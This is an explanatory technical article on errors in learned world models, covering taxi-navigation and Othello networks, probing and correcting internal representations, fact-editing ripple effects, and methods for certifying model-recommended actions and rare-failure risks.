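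The two tasks therefore needed different fixes. On PushT, adding action sequences from recorded demonstrations to the planner's options raised success from 62 to 78 of 96 attempts with the first model. On Metaworld, the demonstrations helped most when the model wasn't used. Executing the average of the most similar demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while using the model to choose among them solved at most 87.

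Even when the model is at fault, its largest error may not be the one to fix. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 300 different action sequences in a simulator, all from the same starting state, and compared the outcomes with the model's predictions. They divided the error into a part common to all the sequences and a part that differed between them. For example, if a courier's model puts the chance of delivery 0.20 too low for both routes, this common error doesn't change the choice of route.

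The part of the error common to all the sequences was larger than the part that differed between them in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the planner's ranking of the sequences more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. Correcting the common part was not clearly better in any of the 16 combinations, but it was clearly better on two tasks in a separate test with a fifth model.

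An error that is the same for every plan can change which plan is chosen, because these planners score a plan by its squared distance from the goal. Suppose the goal is at 0 on a line, and two plans would actually end at 1 and −2. If the model adds 2 to both predictions, they become 3 and 0, and the planner chooses the second plan, which actually ends farther from the goal.

Prediction error can be even more misleading when a model predicts its own internal representation of the next state, because training can make the prediction easy by giving every state nearly the same representation. When Min and colleagues removed the part of the training that prevents this, the prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, and success fell on every task. *VPFlow* (2026) reports the same problem in a cube task, where the prediction error fell almost to zero but the agent never reached the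 goal. Training the model to predict values instead of representations prevented this problem.

Min and colleagues also trained models to predict the differences between actions more accurately. Over 72 training runs, some of these models improved at this, most clearly on a task with a jointed arm. But the researchers could not confirm that planners succeeded more often with these models than with models given the same amount of ordinary training.

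## Can a language model be wrong inside and still perform well?

Researchers could add noise to chosen parts of the key-and-door model because they had written its rules themselves. A language model has no separate part that holds its world model. Whatever it has learned about the world is mixed into the same numbers that produce its next word, and the first stage of training adjusts those numbers only to predict text better. *Are language models rational?* points out that this kind of training doesn't require a true world model. An inaccurate but simpler one is enough if it is the most efficient way to predict the text.

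### Directions through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such inaccuracies in networks that give street directions. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained GPT-2-type networks from scratch to predict the next direction. One network learned only from shortest routes, another from random walks through the streets, and a third from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, to imitate traffic. The third behaved much like the first.

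The networks did very well by the usual standards. Nearly all their predicted moves were legal, meaning that a street leads that way from the current intersection. The shortest-route network gave the true shortest route between new pairs of points 97% of the time. A probe recovered the current intersection from that network's activations in 91% of cases, and from the random-walk network's in 99%.

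Vafa and colleagues then introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move, making sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. The table gives the share of rides that remained valid:

| Chance of a detour at each move | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
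| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average just under 40 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, about two-thirds of rides have no detour. The shortest-route network's 69% success rate therefore suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. Its internal errors did almost no harm until a detour took the taxi off the expected route, and then they did a great deal.

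### Why legal moves prove so little

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to explain how a network can predict legal moves even if it has learned little about the game. Two players drop disks into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

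Their own tests come from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The theorem implies that for any two distinct states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other, though the difference may take several moves to appear. Suppose each column holds six disks, and the first column contains three disks on one board and two on another. Any single next move is legal on both boards, but dropping four more disks into the first column is legal only on the second.

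The *compression* test takes two sequences that lead to the same state, such as two routes that have reached the same corner and are headed for the same destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. The network counts as allowing a move if it gives it a probability above 1%.

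A perfect model scores 1 on both tests. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 on compression and recognised only 20% of the continuations that separate different states. The random-walk network recognised all of them, but scored 0.50 on compression. When Vafa and colleagues looked only one move ahead, this network also scored 1 on compression, so its failures appeared only in longer continuations.

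Compression is a severe test, however. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations and counted the pair as a failure if any continuation contained a disallowed move. If continuations failed independently, a failure rate of about 2.3% per continuation would lower the score to 0.50.

Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from each network's routes, adding a false street only where a route required one. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

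Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and reached a different diagnosis. They found that the network's map, or transition model, was largely correct, but on long and unusual rides the network misrepresented its current state, meaning its position on that map. An error in either the map or the position can produce an illegal turn, so the routes alone could not show which was responsible.

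The original diagnosis fits the shortest-route network better. Beckmann and colleagues could read the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy at only 12.7% of intersections. This is compatible with the 2024 probe's 91% accuracy, which is averaged over positions and so gives more weight to intersections that lie on many routes. The network gave excellent directions despite a poor internal map, as long as nobody forced it off its route.

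### Othello, logic puzzles and conversations

Training data made an even larger difference in Othello. Vafa and colleagues compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on synthetic games. Both produced valid games every time when they chose all their own moves. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the network's moves, the championship network produced a valid game only 5% of the time, and the synthetic network 97%. The championship network's compression score was 0.00, and the synthetic network's was 0.98. The championship network probably did worse because championship games contain few of the odd positions that random moves create.

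These taxi and Othello networks were trained only on sequences of moves. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their failures show what can go wrong, but not how often it goes wrong in a general-purpose language model.

Vafa and colleagues tested general-purpose models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of statements left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. All eight models are now old. Reasoning mistakes would also lower the score, so the test doesn't prove that the models represented the seating wrongly.

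*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues) asked yes-or-no questions about conversations before and after small changes. For example, changing "I left the watermelons there" to "I left the oranges there" changes the answer to a question about where the oranges are. Llama-3.1-8B answered 74.5% of questions correctly for the original conversations and 72.1% for the altered ones, but it was right on both the original and all its altered versions in only 49.0% of cases. Part of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one. But the model also had a strong bias towards "no". It was right on 94.6% of questions whose answer was "no" and 54.9% of those whose answer was "yes", so some of its correct answers may have come more from this bias than from keeping track of the conversation.

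*World Agent* (2026) tests models on a longer task, in which a model keeps a fictional world running by turning story events into correct changes of state and carrying their consequences forward. Across eight models, scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. Every model was weakest at checking causal relations. This benchmark also grades outputs, so it can't distinguish a wrong internal state from a correct one that the model failed to use.

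### Good orbits and bad forces

Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses to predict the planets' orbits before Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a network of 109 million parameters on simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

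They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, giving it a small share of the correct answers. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor. In a larger test, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Gravity is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas for the network's predictions. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

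A cautious conclusion is that the network had no representation of masses and forces that the extra training could easily use. This doesn't prove that it had contained five false laws of gravity, because it had never had to predict forces before the extra training, and formulas fitted to poor predictions may vary from sample to sample. The simulation also left out the pull between planets, so every orbit was a fixed ellipse, and a network could extend one from earlier positions without working out any masses. Lacking a usable representation of masses and forces would therefore hurt its force predictions but not its predictions of these orbits.

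The orbit experiment is one case of a general method, which the 2025 study calls an inductive bias probe. The experimenter invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state of the world, trains the network briefly on each, and examines its answers to new inputs rather than reading its activations, as an ordinary probe would. If the network has learned the state, it should give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, and often different answers for inputs that lead to different states.

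A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than the 0.71 scored by the same network without that training. For telling different boards apart, the trained network scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Other types of network did score higher on the first measure after Othello training. Networks with better scores also tended to be better at learning to answer new questions about the board, such as which player had more pieces.

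Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping together different boards that allow the same next moves. To check, they trained networks to draw the board. The drawings were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Such errors don't affect a network's choice of a legal move, but they can make it miscount the pieces.

### A partial model with rules of thumb

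A network doesn't have to rely on a world model for every prediction. Li and colleagues, who defined a world model as a readable representation of the current state, suggest that many networks combine one with miscellaneous heuristics. Their example is OthelloGPT, which careful studies found uses both a representation of the board and brittle rules to make predictions. Vafa and colleagues (2025) cite other work that describes OthelloGPT's calculations as a bag of heuristics.

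Suppose a network that navigates a taxi has an accurate map of most streets but a false map of a few blocks. It has also learned the rule that a taxi travelling north along an avenue can usually continue north. On an ordinary ride through the badly mapped blocks, the rule gives a legal move, so the error in the map does no harm. If a detour sends the taxi down a side street, the rule no longer applies and the network may rely on the false map. A designer who tested only ordinary rides would wrongly attribute the legal moves in those blocks to the map.

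Accurate readings from a probe don't rule out such a mixture. Li and colleagues treat a probe that does much better than chance, but not perfectly, as evidence of a world model that explains only part of what the network does. They also describe *local* world models, which work for some kinds of input and not for others, and think these may be the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems. For instance, a language model might track objects correctly in stories about a kitchen but have no comparable representation for a chemistry laboratory.

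Two further conditions avoid crediting the network for information already available in its input or required output. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple probe can't read the same state directly from the input. It is *emergent* only if the state isn't already easy to read from the output the network is trained to produce. For example, if a network is trained to label reviews as positive or negative, a representation of the reviewer's mood in its activations isn't emergent, because the label already indicates the mood.

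### When is a wrong representation a false belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for when it is useful to call a representation a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires a probe's readings to be mostly right on questions that the model has had ample chance to learn, so the model can still be wrong about some things. But accuracy alone can mislead. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that seemed to show whether a model took a statement to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the original statements.

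Coherence requires the readings to be consistent with each other. If one reading strongly indicates that the cup is to the right of the dog, another should indicate that the dog is to the left of the cup. An experimenter can check this without knowing where the cup is. But many other properties are just as coherent as truth, including what most people in the West believe, so coherent readings may track one of those properties instead.

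Uniformity requires the same method of reading representations to work across subjects. A probe that works for cities should also work for plants or numbers, which would let researchers use it where they don't already know the answers. The last criterion, use, requires the model's output to depend on the representation in the way that action depends on belief. If a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, changing its representation of whether umbrellas keep people dry should change the advice.

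Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model represents truth poorly and its misrepresentations don't affect its performance, it isn't worthwhile to call those representations beliefs. We attribute beliefs to a system partly to explain its success, and a representation that makes no difference to success doesn't help explain it.

This claim concerns a representation that is poor in general, so it leaves room for a harmless false belief within a good one, even though correcting that belief wouldn't improve performance. Suppose a model correctly represents the departure times of hundreds of trains and uses them to plan journeys, but has the wrong time for one train that nobody has asked about. Because the representation as a whole is accurate and in use, it is reasonable to call the wrong time a false belief, and so far a harmless one.

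A false belief can be harmless even while the model is using it. If the model believes a departure is at 23:12 when it is at 23:10, and the traveller's bus arrives at 23:00, using the wrong time in the calculation doesn't change the advice. False content that no output depends on is also harmless, but it isn't a belief by the criterion of use.

When a designer finds a false reading in a model's representation, it matters whether the model uses that representation, because if it does, the error may become harmful when the task changes. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest testing for use by checking whether performance improves when false beliefs become true. This test can't detect use if the error is harmless on the current tasks, because correcting it won't improve performance. The experimenter then has to try another task, or make a larger change to the representation and see whether the output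 changes accordingly.

### Testing a suspected misbelief

A full test has five steps: read the represented state, compare it with the true state, change it to check whether the output depends on it, correct it where it is wrong, and measure whether task success improves. Beckmann and colleagues took all five steps with the random-walk taxi network.

To read the taxi's position, they averaged the network's activations over many visits to each intersection and subtracted the overall average. This gave each intersection its own direction in activation space. On new rides, they predicted the taxi's intersection by finding the average closest to the current activations. The prediction matched the taxi's true position 99.7% of the time.

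The researchers also checked whether the network represented the streets. They inserted the direction for one intersection, supplied a move, and recorded which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Separate probes, tested at intersections left out of their training, identified the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time.

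In the third step, the experimenters "teleported" the taxi by changing the position represented in the network. For example, when the taxi was just south of its destination and the right move was north, they replaced its represented position with that of an intersection just east of the destination, from which the right move is west. In 200 such scenes, the network chose the move that suited the false position 93% of the time. It never did so without the change, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted the directions that represent random intersections. The network therefore uses its represented position to choose moves.

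The correction added the direction for the true intersection after every move. In rides between points much farther apart than in training, it raised the share without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, which eliminated about two-thirds of the failures. Success in a detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains mean that some of the position errors met the definition of a harmful error. But the correction also strengthened positions that were already right, so the gains don't measure only the harm from wrong positions.

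Beckmann and colleagues also explain why some position errors did no harm. The network stores 4,516 intersections in a fairly small part of its activation space, so the directions that represent them overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, a similar direction can become stronger, and the network mistakes one intersection for another. But intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. In the typical harmless error, every move that was legal at the mistaken intersection was also legal at the true one. The network could then recover the right position from its record of recent positions before the error affected later moves.

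Slips that led to an illegal move typically confused less similar intersections, which shared only a third of their legal moves. These slips caused 25% of the illegal moves. In another 24%, the true intersection still had the strongest signal, but weaker signals from wrong intersections added up to favour an illegal move. A probe that reports only the strongest signal would give a correct reading just before such a failure.

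The grouping of states by legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found in Othello can therefore exist alongside a good map. It can even keep the network's errors from causing illegal moves, but it doesn't prevent legal moves that are wrong for the task. If the network confuses two corners that allow the same turns but lie on opposite sides of the destination, the taxi may make a legal turn in the wrong direction.

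Navigation can also improve without a better map. A narrower network trained on the same kind of data represented intersections about as accurately but made a third as many slips and succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides. These slips were most common late in a ride when the destination was still far away, a situation that rarely occurs in training. Beckmann and colleagues suggest including more such rides in the training data.

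Many studies carry out only some of the five steps. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues read the taxi's position, compared it with the true position, and measured performance under detours, but they didn't edit the network's activations. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (2026) used probes to read positions in a maze from a model that handles both text and images. After the model was trained on maze problems with the coordinates hidden, the readings were almost perfect, while readings from a network with random weights were no better than guessing. These readings alone don't show whether the model's answers depended on the positions.

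Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the board represented inside OthelloGPT and found that the predicted moves changed to match. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein describe, looked for a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones. They then altered the activations so that a true statement looked false, or the reverse, and checked whether the model's judgement changed. Both experiments test whether the network uses a representation, not how much better a system would do if someone corrected its existing errors.

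Vashistha and colleagues come closer to measuring harm, but they don't identify an error. They switch off one part of a layer at a time and call the layer harmful if the model's accuracy rises. This resembles the definition of a harmful error, but switching off part of a layer removes everything that part does, so we can't tell from the gain in accuracy which false content was responsible, or whether there was any.

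Correcting a general-purpose model is harder than correcting a taxi network. Beckmann and colleagues knew the true position after every move, and a ride has only one position to correct at a time. A language model's answer may depend on hundreds of facts, some of them disputed, and the same fact may matter to thousands of tasks.

### How far does one false fact spread?

In fact-editing experiments, researchers put a false fact into a language model and see which other answers change. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues changed the weights of a single layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model also gave the false location when they reworded the prompt, so the edit had changed more than one memorised sentence.

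The consequences of an edit spread much less reliably. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits by asking about facts that should change as a result. For example, if an edit gives someone a new father, the father's other children should become that person's siblings. The editing methods often failed to make these changes. *MQuAKE*, by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), found a similar failure with questions that combine several facts. After an edit changed a country's leader, a model could name the new leader but often not the leader's spouse.

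An edited error can therefore harm one task but barely affect another that depends on the same fact. A model might answer "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is, but still recommend the tower to someone planning a week in Paris, only because the error hasn't affected its travel advice. These experiments used models that are now old, and an error learned in ordinary training may affect more related answers than an edited one, because texts that repeat a false claim often repeat its consequences too.

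## Can harmful errors be told from harmless ones in advance?

A designer about to deploy a system usually knows that its world model contains errors but not where they are, unlike researchers who add noise to a grid or edit a false fact into a language model. To tell harmful errors from harmless ones in advance, the designer must predict which will lower the return. This is hard because nobody knows all the future tasks, beliefs combine in new inferences, and the events that decide success may be rare. It also seems circular, since working out which features matter appears to require a correct model.

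### Unknown tasks and new inferences

Almost any error can be harmful for some task, so if we count every possible task, there are almost no harmless errors to identify. An error about the chance of an event, for example, can become harmful if someone asks the system to bet on that event. In Wang and colleagues' grid, the noise in the colour became harmful when the colour marked the goal.

Designers rarely have to plan for every possible task. They can separate harmful errors from harmless ones before each new task starts, rather than once and for all before the system first runs. A warehouse that gives its robots a new job twice a year has time to check again before each one. This is much harder for a general-purpose assistant, because its users give it new tasks every minute.

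A harmless false belief can become harmful when an agent combines it with a new true one, even if the agent's tasks stay the same. Suppose a household robot falsely believes that a bathroom cleaner contains no bleach. This is harmless as long as the robot only mops with it. Then the robot learns that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas. It looks for a cleaner that is safe to mix with an ammonia-based one and picks the bathroom cleaner. If a designer had earlier tested each belief by correcting it and checking whether the return rose, this one would have seemed harmless. Testing every combination of beliefs isn't practical, because 1,000 beliefs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

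It is often easier to check a plan's conclusion than the beliefs behind it. By the regret rule, the loss is at most the combined error in the predicted values of the chosen action and the best one, however many beliefs are false. For example, testing whether the two cleaners are safe to mix works whatever beliefs might lead the robot to mix them. The test happens just before the robot acts, which is later than a designer might like but early enough to prevent the damage.

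### Does finding the relevant errors require a correct model?

Wang and colleagues could weight the features of their grid by importance only because they knew the best achievable return from every state. They had calculated it for all 16,384 combinations of the relevant features, using the true rules of the grid. A designer who had those rules could give them to the planner, and would not need a learned model or a list of its errors.

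If the designer calculates the values with the learned model, an error in the model can make that same error look unimportant. Suppose the model falsely predicts that every door is unlocked. Carrying a key then adds nothing to the predicted return, so the feature "carrying" gets a weight of zero, and the designer ignores all errors about keys. When Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the weights from a learned model, about 40% of the total weight went to irrelevant features.

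A designer who has only the learned model therefore cannot escape this circle, but most designers know more. In Wang and colleagues' noise experiments, a list of relevant features worked as well as exact weights, and people can often write such a list from the system's purpose. The list can still be wrong, because calling a feature irrelevant is a claim about how the world works.

An engineer can also identify some harmless errors from rough limits on value, without knowing the exact value of any state. Suppose the engineer knows that a warehouse robot can recover from any wrong turn at a loss of at most 2 points. If the model assigns 1% of the probability of an action's outcomes to the wrong states, the action's value changes by at most 0.02. Two such errors can't reverse a choice between actions whose values differ by more than 0.04, so the engineer can ignore them for that choice.

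The exact formula for the error in a policy's predicted return also helps, because it weights each wrong transition by the return that the model itself predicts from the next state, and the designer already has those predictions. Suppose the model predicts a return of 10 after a successful grasp and 0 after a miss. If it predicts that a grasp will succeed but the robot always misses, trying the grasp reveals a 10-point error, even if no one knows the true values. The circularity remains only for actions that nobody has tried.

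### Why a failure may not reveal its cause

A designer might hope to learn which errors are harmful by letting the system fail a few times where failure is cheap. Zhu and colleagues proved that watching failures isn't always enough. They split the regret into two parts:

J\* − J(π̂) = [ J\* − J(π°) ] + [ J(π°) − J(π̂) ]

Here J\* is the best possible return, π̂ is the policy the planner chooses with the learned model, and π° is the policy it would choose with a correct model. The first bracket is the loss due to the decision rule, because it would remain even with a correct model. The second is the loss due to the model, which can be negative because an error sometimes helps a poor planner.

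Their proof uses a case like this. A robot earns 1 point for reaching the roof by lift A, B or C. Its model predicts that none of the lifts work. Its planner considers only A and B and chooses A if they tie, so the robot takes A every time. In reality A is broken and C works, so the robot earns nothing.

If lift B works, the whole loss comes from the model, because a planner with a correct model would have taken B. If B is broken, the loss comes from the decision rule, because the planner would have taken A and ignored C even with a correct model. If B works 70% of the time, the model accounts for 0.7 of the loss and the decision rule for 0.3. The robot never tries B, so its record is the same in all these cases, and the model predicted every recorded event correctly.

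More recordings don't help, and neither does knowing exactly how the planner and the model work. Zhu and colleagues proved that any method of dividing the blame from such records must be wrong by at least half the total loss, on average, in at least one of the possible cases. A method that has to choose between the two extreme cases isn't guaranteed to do better than a coin toss.

Having the robot lift B shows which of the possible worlds is the real one, because they differ only in the result of that action. In an experiment with 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed only in one untried action, Zhu and colleagues assigned the blame correctly 50.25% of the time without trying that action. With the largest number of trials, they assigned it correctly every time.

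The theorem shows only that some failures are ambiguous. The methods that found the cause of a failure in Pong and in robot-arm tasks worked because they used information beyond the record, such as replays with part of the world changed or a solution already known to work. Zhu and colleagues also show how many runs it takes to measure the two parts of the loss directly. With returns between 0 and 1, running π̂ and π° 1,000 times each is enough to estimate the model's part to within 0.10 with 95% confidence. But finding π° requires a correct model, so this method is mainly useful in simulators.

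### When should an agent accept its model's advice?

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Frontier, doesn't require anyone to assign blame. It compares a reference action, such as a familiar route, with an alternative that the model recommends, and calculates

T = S − B − ξ

S is the estimated advantage of the alternative, in points of return. B is an upper bound on how far the model's errors could distort that estimate. ξ allows for the limited number of imagined runs used to compute it. The agent takes the alternative only if T is positive.

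Suppose S is 0.10 and ξ is 0.02. If B is 0.05, T is 0.03 and the agent takes the new route. If B is 0.09, T is −0.01, so the agent stays on the familiar route and gathers evidence about the new one. If S is only 0.01, the apparent advantage could be noise in the imagined runs, so real trials aren't yet worthwhile. The agent can reduce ξ by imagining more runs, but it needs evidence from the real environment to reduce B. A negative T means only that the evidence isn't yet good enough; the model may still be right.

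One way to set B is to use past decisions for which the true advantage is known. For each one, the designer makes a rough advance estimate, u, of the error in the predicted advantage, then subtracts u from the actual error. With 99 past decisions and a tolerated failure rate of 5%, the designer sorts these differences and adds the 95th smallest to the u for the new decision. B is this sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The true error exceeds B at most 5% of the time, however inaccurate u is, but an inaccurate u makes B large and the agent overly cautious.

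This guarantee requires the new decision to come from the same population as the past ones. If the task, the planner or the environment changes, the designer must recalibrate, so the method doesn't solve the problem of unknown tasks. The method also needs the true advantages for the past decisions, which must come from a source other than the model.

The guarantee is also weak when the agent accepts few proposals. If the total chance that B or ξ is too small is 5%, then at most 5% of all proposals are both accepted and unhelpful. But if the agent accepts only 10% of proposals, up to half of the accepted proposals could be unhelpful. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

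### The price of a small margin

Certifying a choice gets expensive as the margin shrinks. Zhu and colleagues consider an action that succeeds half the time and an alternative that succeeds with probability 0.5 + γ or 0.5 − γ. Suppose a test must accept the alternative at least 95% of the time when it is better, and at most 5% of the time when it is worse. They proved that any such test needs at least

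n ≥ 2.65 / (16 γ²)

trials. For γ = 0.10 this is 17, and for γ = 0.01 it is 1,657. A margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials. In a simulated version of this problem, the number of trials grew almost exactly as the formula predicts.

For a single decision, the cases that are hardest to certify are also those where a mistake does the least harm. Leaving them uncertified may be sensible, unless the agent will repeat the decision thousands of times.

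A designer can instead test the whole transition model once and use the result for every later comparison. In one simulation with 200 comparisons, a shared test took 664 trials, while a fresh test for each comparison took 350,400 in total. But the shared test needs trials of every action in every state. For a task with 16 states, 4 actions and 4 steps worth up to 1 point each, Zhu and colleagues' formula gives a figure of about 251,000 trials for certifying every advantage of at least 1.2 points, even if the learned model is perfect. That many trials is certain to be enough, and fewer may do, but no one could test a household robot this way.

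Over 11,520 requests in small simulated worlds, an agent that accepted every alternative with a positive predicted advantage made a harmful choice 5.10% of the time. An agent using the full rule did so 0.30% of the time.

### Dual-Frontier with language models

Zhu and colleagues also tested the rule on language models that call software tools, for example to look up a flight or book a room. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, first wrote a tool call. A second language model, Qwen-AgentWorld, served as the world model, proposing a revised call and predicting its consequences. The rules under comparison differed only in which revisions they accepted. The table gives the percentage of requests in which the final call was entirely correct on three benchmarks:

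| Accept the revision | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Always | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.8 |
| If S is positive | 65.4 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| If T is positive | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 91.6 |

Taken at face value, this is a large improvement. Most of the gain over accepting every revision comes from the simplest step, rejecting revisions that the world model doesn't rate as better. The allowances for error add another 7 points on average, and on BFCL v4 the rule helps with them but hurts without them. The averages for a second model, Qwen3-8B, were similar: 92.0% with the full rule, 50.7% when accepting every revision and 74.0% when accepting none.

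However, either some of the reported figures or the description of the rules must be wrong. On BFCL v4, the full rule accepted 55.6% of Llama's revisions, and for those requests its final call was the same as if it had always accepted. The two rules could therefore differ on at most 44.4% of requests, but their reported success rates differ by 55.6 points. Another rule, based on the world model's confidence, accepted over 98% of the revisions, yet its reported success rate was 13 to 22 points higher than that of always accepting them. The paper is still under review, and until the discrepancy is resolved, the tool-use results are weak support for the method. The theorems and the small simulations don't depend on those results.

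The test conditions were also favourable. Zhu and colleagues calibrated B on 20% of each benchmark, using the answer key, and tested it on the rest, so the test requests closely resembled the calibration requests. An agent that meets a new kind of request has neither similar requests nor correct answers to calibrate on.

### How many trials rule out a rare disaster?

The courier robot needed about 600 crossings without an accident to show that the bridge's risk was below the break-even point of 0.005. That number comes from the chance of n crossings without an accident, which is (1 − q)ⁿ if the true risk is q. For 95% confidence, the designer needs enough crossings that a risk of 0.005 would have produced an accident 95% of the time:

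0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 598

Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation. If none of n patients had a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n (*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*). For 600 patients, the limit is 0.005. If one accident occurs, about 950 crossings are needed to reach the same limit.

Even a safe robot may fail the test. If the true risk is 0.001, a fifth of the limit, there is a 45% chance of at least one accident in 600 crossings. After an accident, the designer would have lost a robot without showing that the bridge was safe enough.

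The result applies only to the conditions of the test. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, notes that the 3/n rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If 50 of the 600 crossings were in rain, the upper limit on the risk in rain is 3/50, or 6%, which is twelve times the break-even risk. If none were on ice, the test gives no limit for ice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless the investigators looked thoroughly and for long enough. A robot that cracks a wheel on the bridge and breaks down the next day would count as a success if nobody checked it afterwards.

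For self-driving cars, the test mileage required becomes impractical. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, the report behind this figure, Kalra and Paddock estimated that existing test fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive far enough, and concluded that test-driving alone can't provide sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries.

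Running the trials inside the world model is fast and safe, but it can't reveal a danger missing from the model. For example, if the model contains no ice, none of the simulated crossings will include an accident on ice, however many are run.

Partial knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose an engineer knows that only strong gusts can blow the courier robot off the bridge, and that they occur on one crossing in 100. The total risk per crossing is then below 0.005 if the robot survives more than half of the gusts. Five tests in artificial gusts without a fall are enough to show this with 95% confidence, since a robot that fell half the time would survive all five only about 3% of the time. These five tests replace 600 ordinary crossings, but only if the engineer is right about what can go wrong and how often. They would not detect a risk from ice on the bridge, for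 example.

### Predicting errors from gaps in the training data

Trials would be more efficient if designers knew where the model was likely to be wrong. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that errors are concentrated where training data are scarce. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters to predict video from actions, using recordings of 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and Atari games. Its predictions often looked convincing but differed from what the simulator would have done.

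Some errors arose before the model had predicted anything. It could place the agent and goal of an unfamiliar maze correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In other cases, the predicted video was plausible but largely didn't reflect the action. Longer predictions sometimes included impossible events, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that don't require knowing the right answer. The first turns the predicted state into an image and back, and measures how much it changes. The second measures how much the prediction shifts during the last steps of the calculation that produces it. The third repeats the prediction with different random numbers and measures how much the results differ. They divided each signal by the usual amount of movement in the task, because busy scenes raise all three. On about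 9,000 test sequences, each signal's rank correlation with the quality of the model's predictions had a magnitude of about 0.80.

They then used the first signal to choose which data to collect on ten new tasks. The system imagined several courses of action, carried out the one with the highest value of that signal, and recorded what happened. The table shows how 50 recordings per task changed the model's predictions and the success of a planner that used the model. "Prediction quality" compares the predicted video with repeating the last image, and task scores run from 0 to 1.

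| Source of the new recordings | Prediction quality (decibels) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Actions with a high warning signal | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human players | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Targeted collection did nearly as well as expert data, without needing an expert. Recordings of random actions made the predictions far more accurate but the planner slightly worse. That drop may be chance, since there were only three attempts per task, but the large gain in accuracy still produced no visible gain in success. Hansen and Wang suggest that success depends mainly on accuracy in the narrow range of situations that a task involves.

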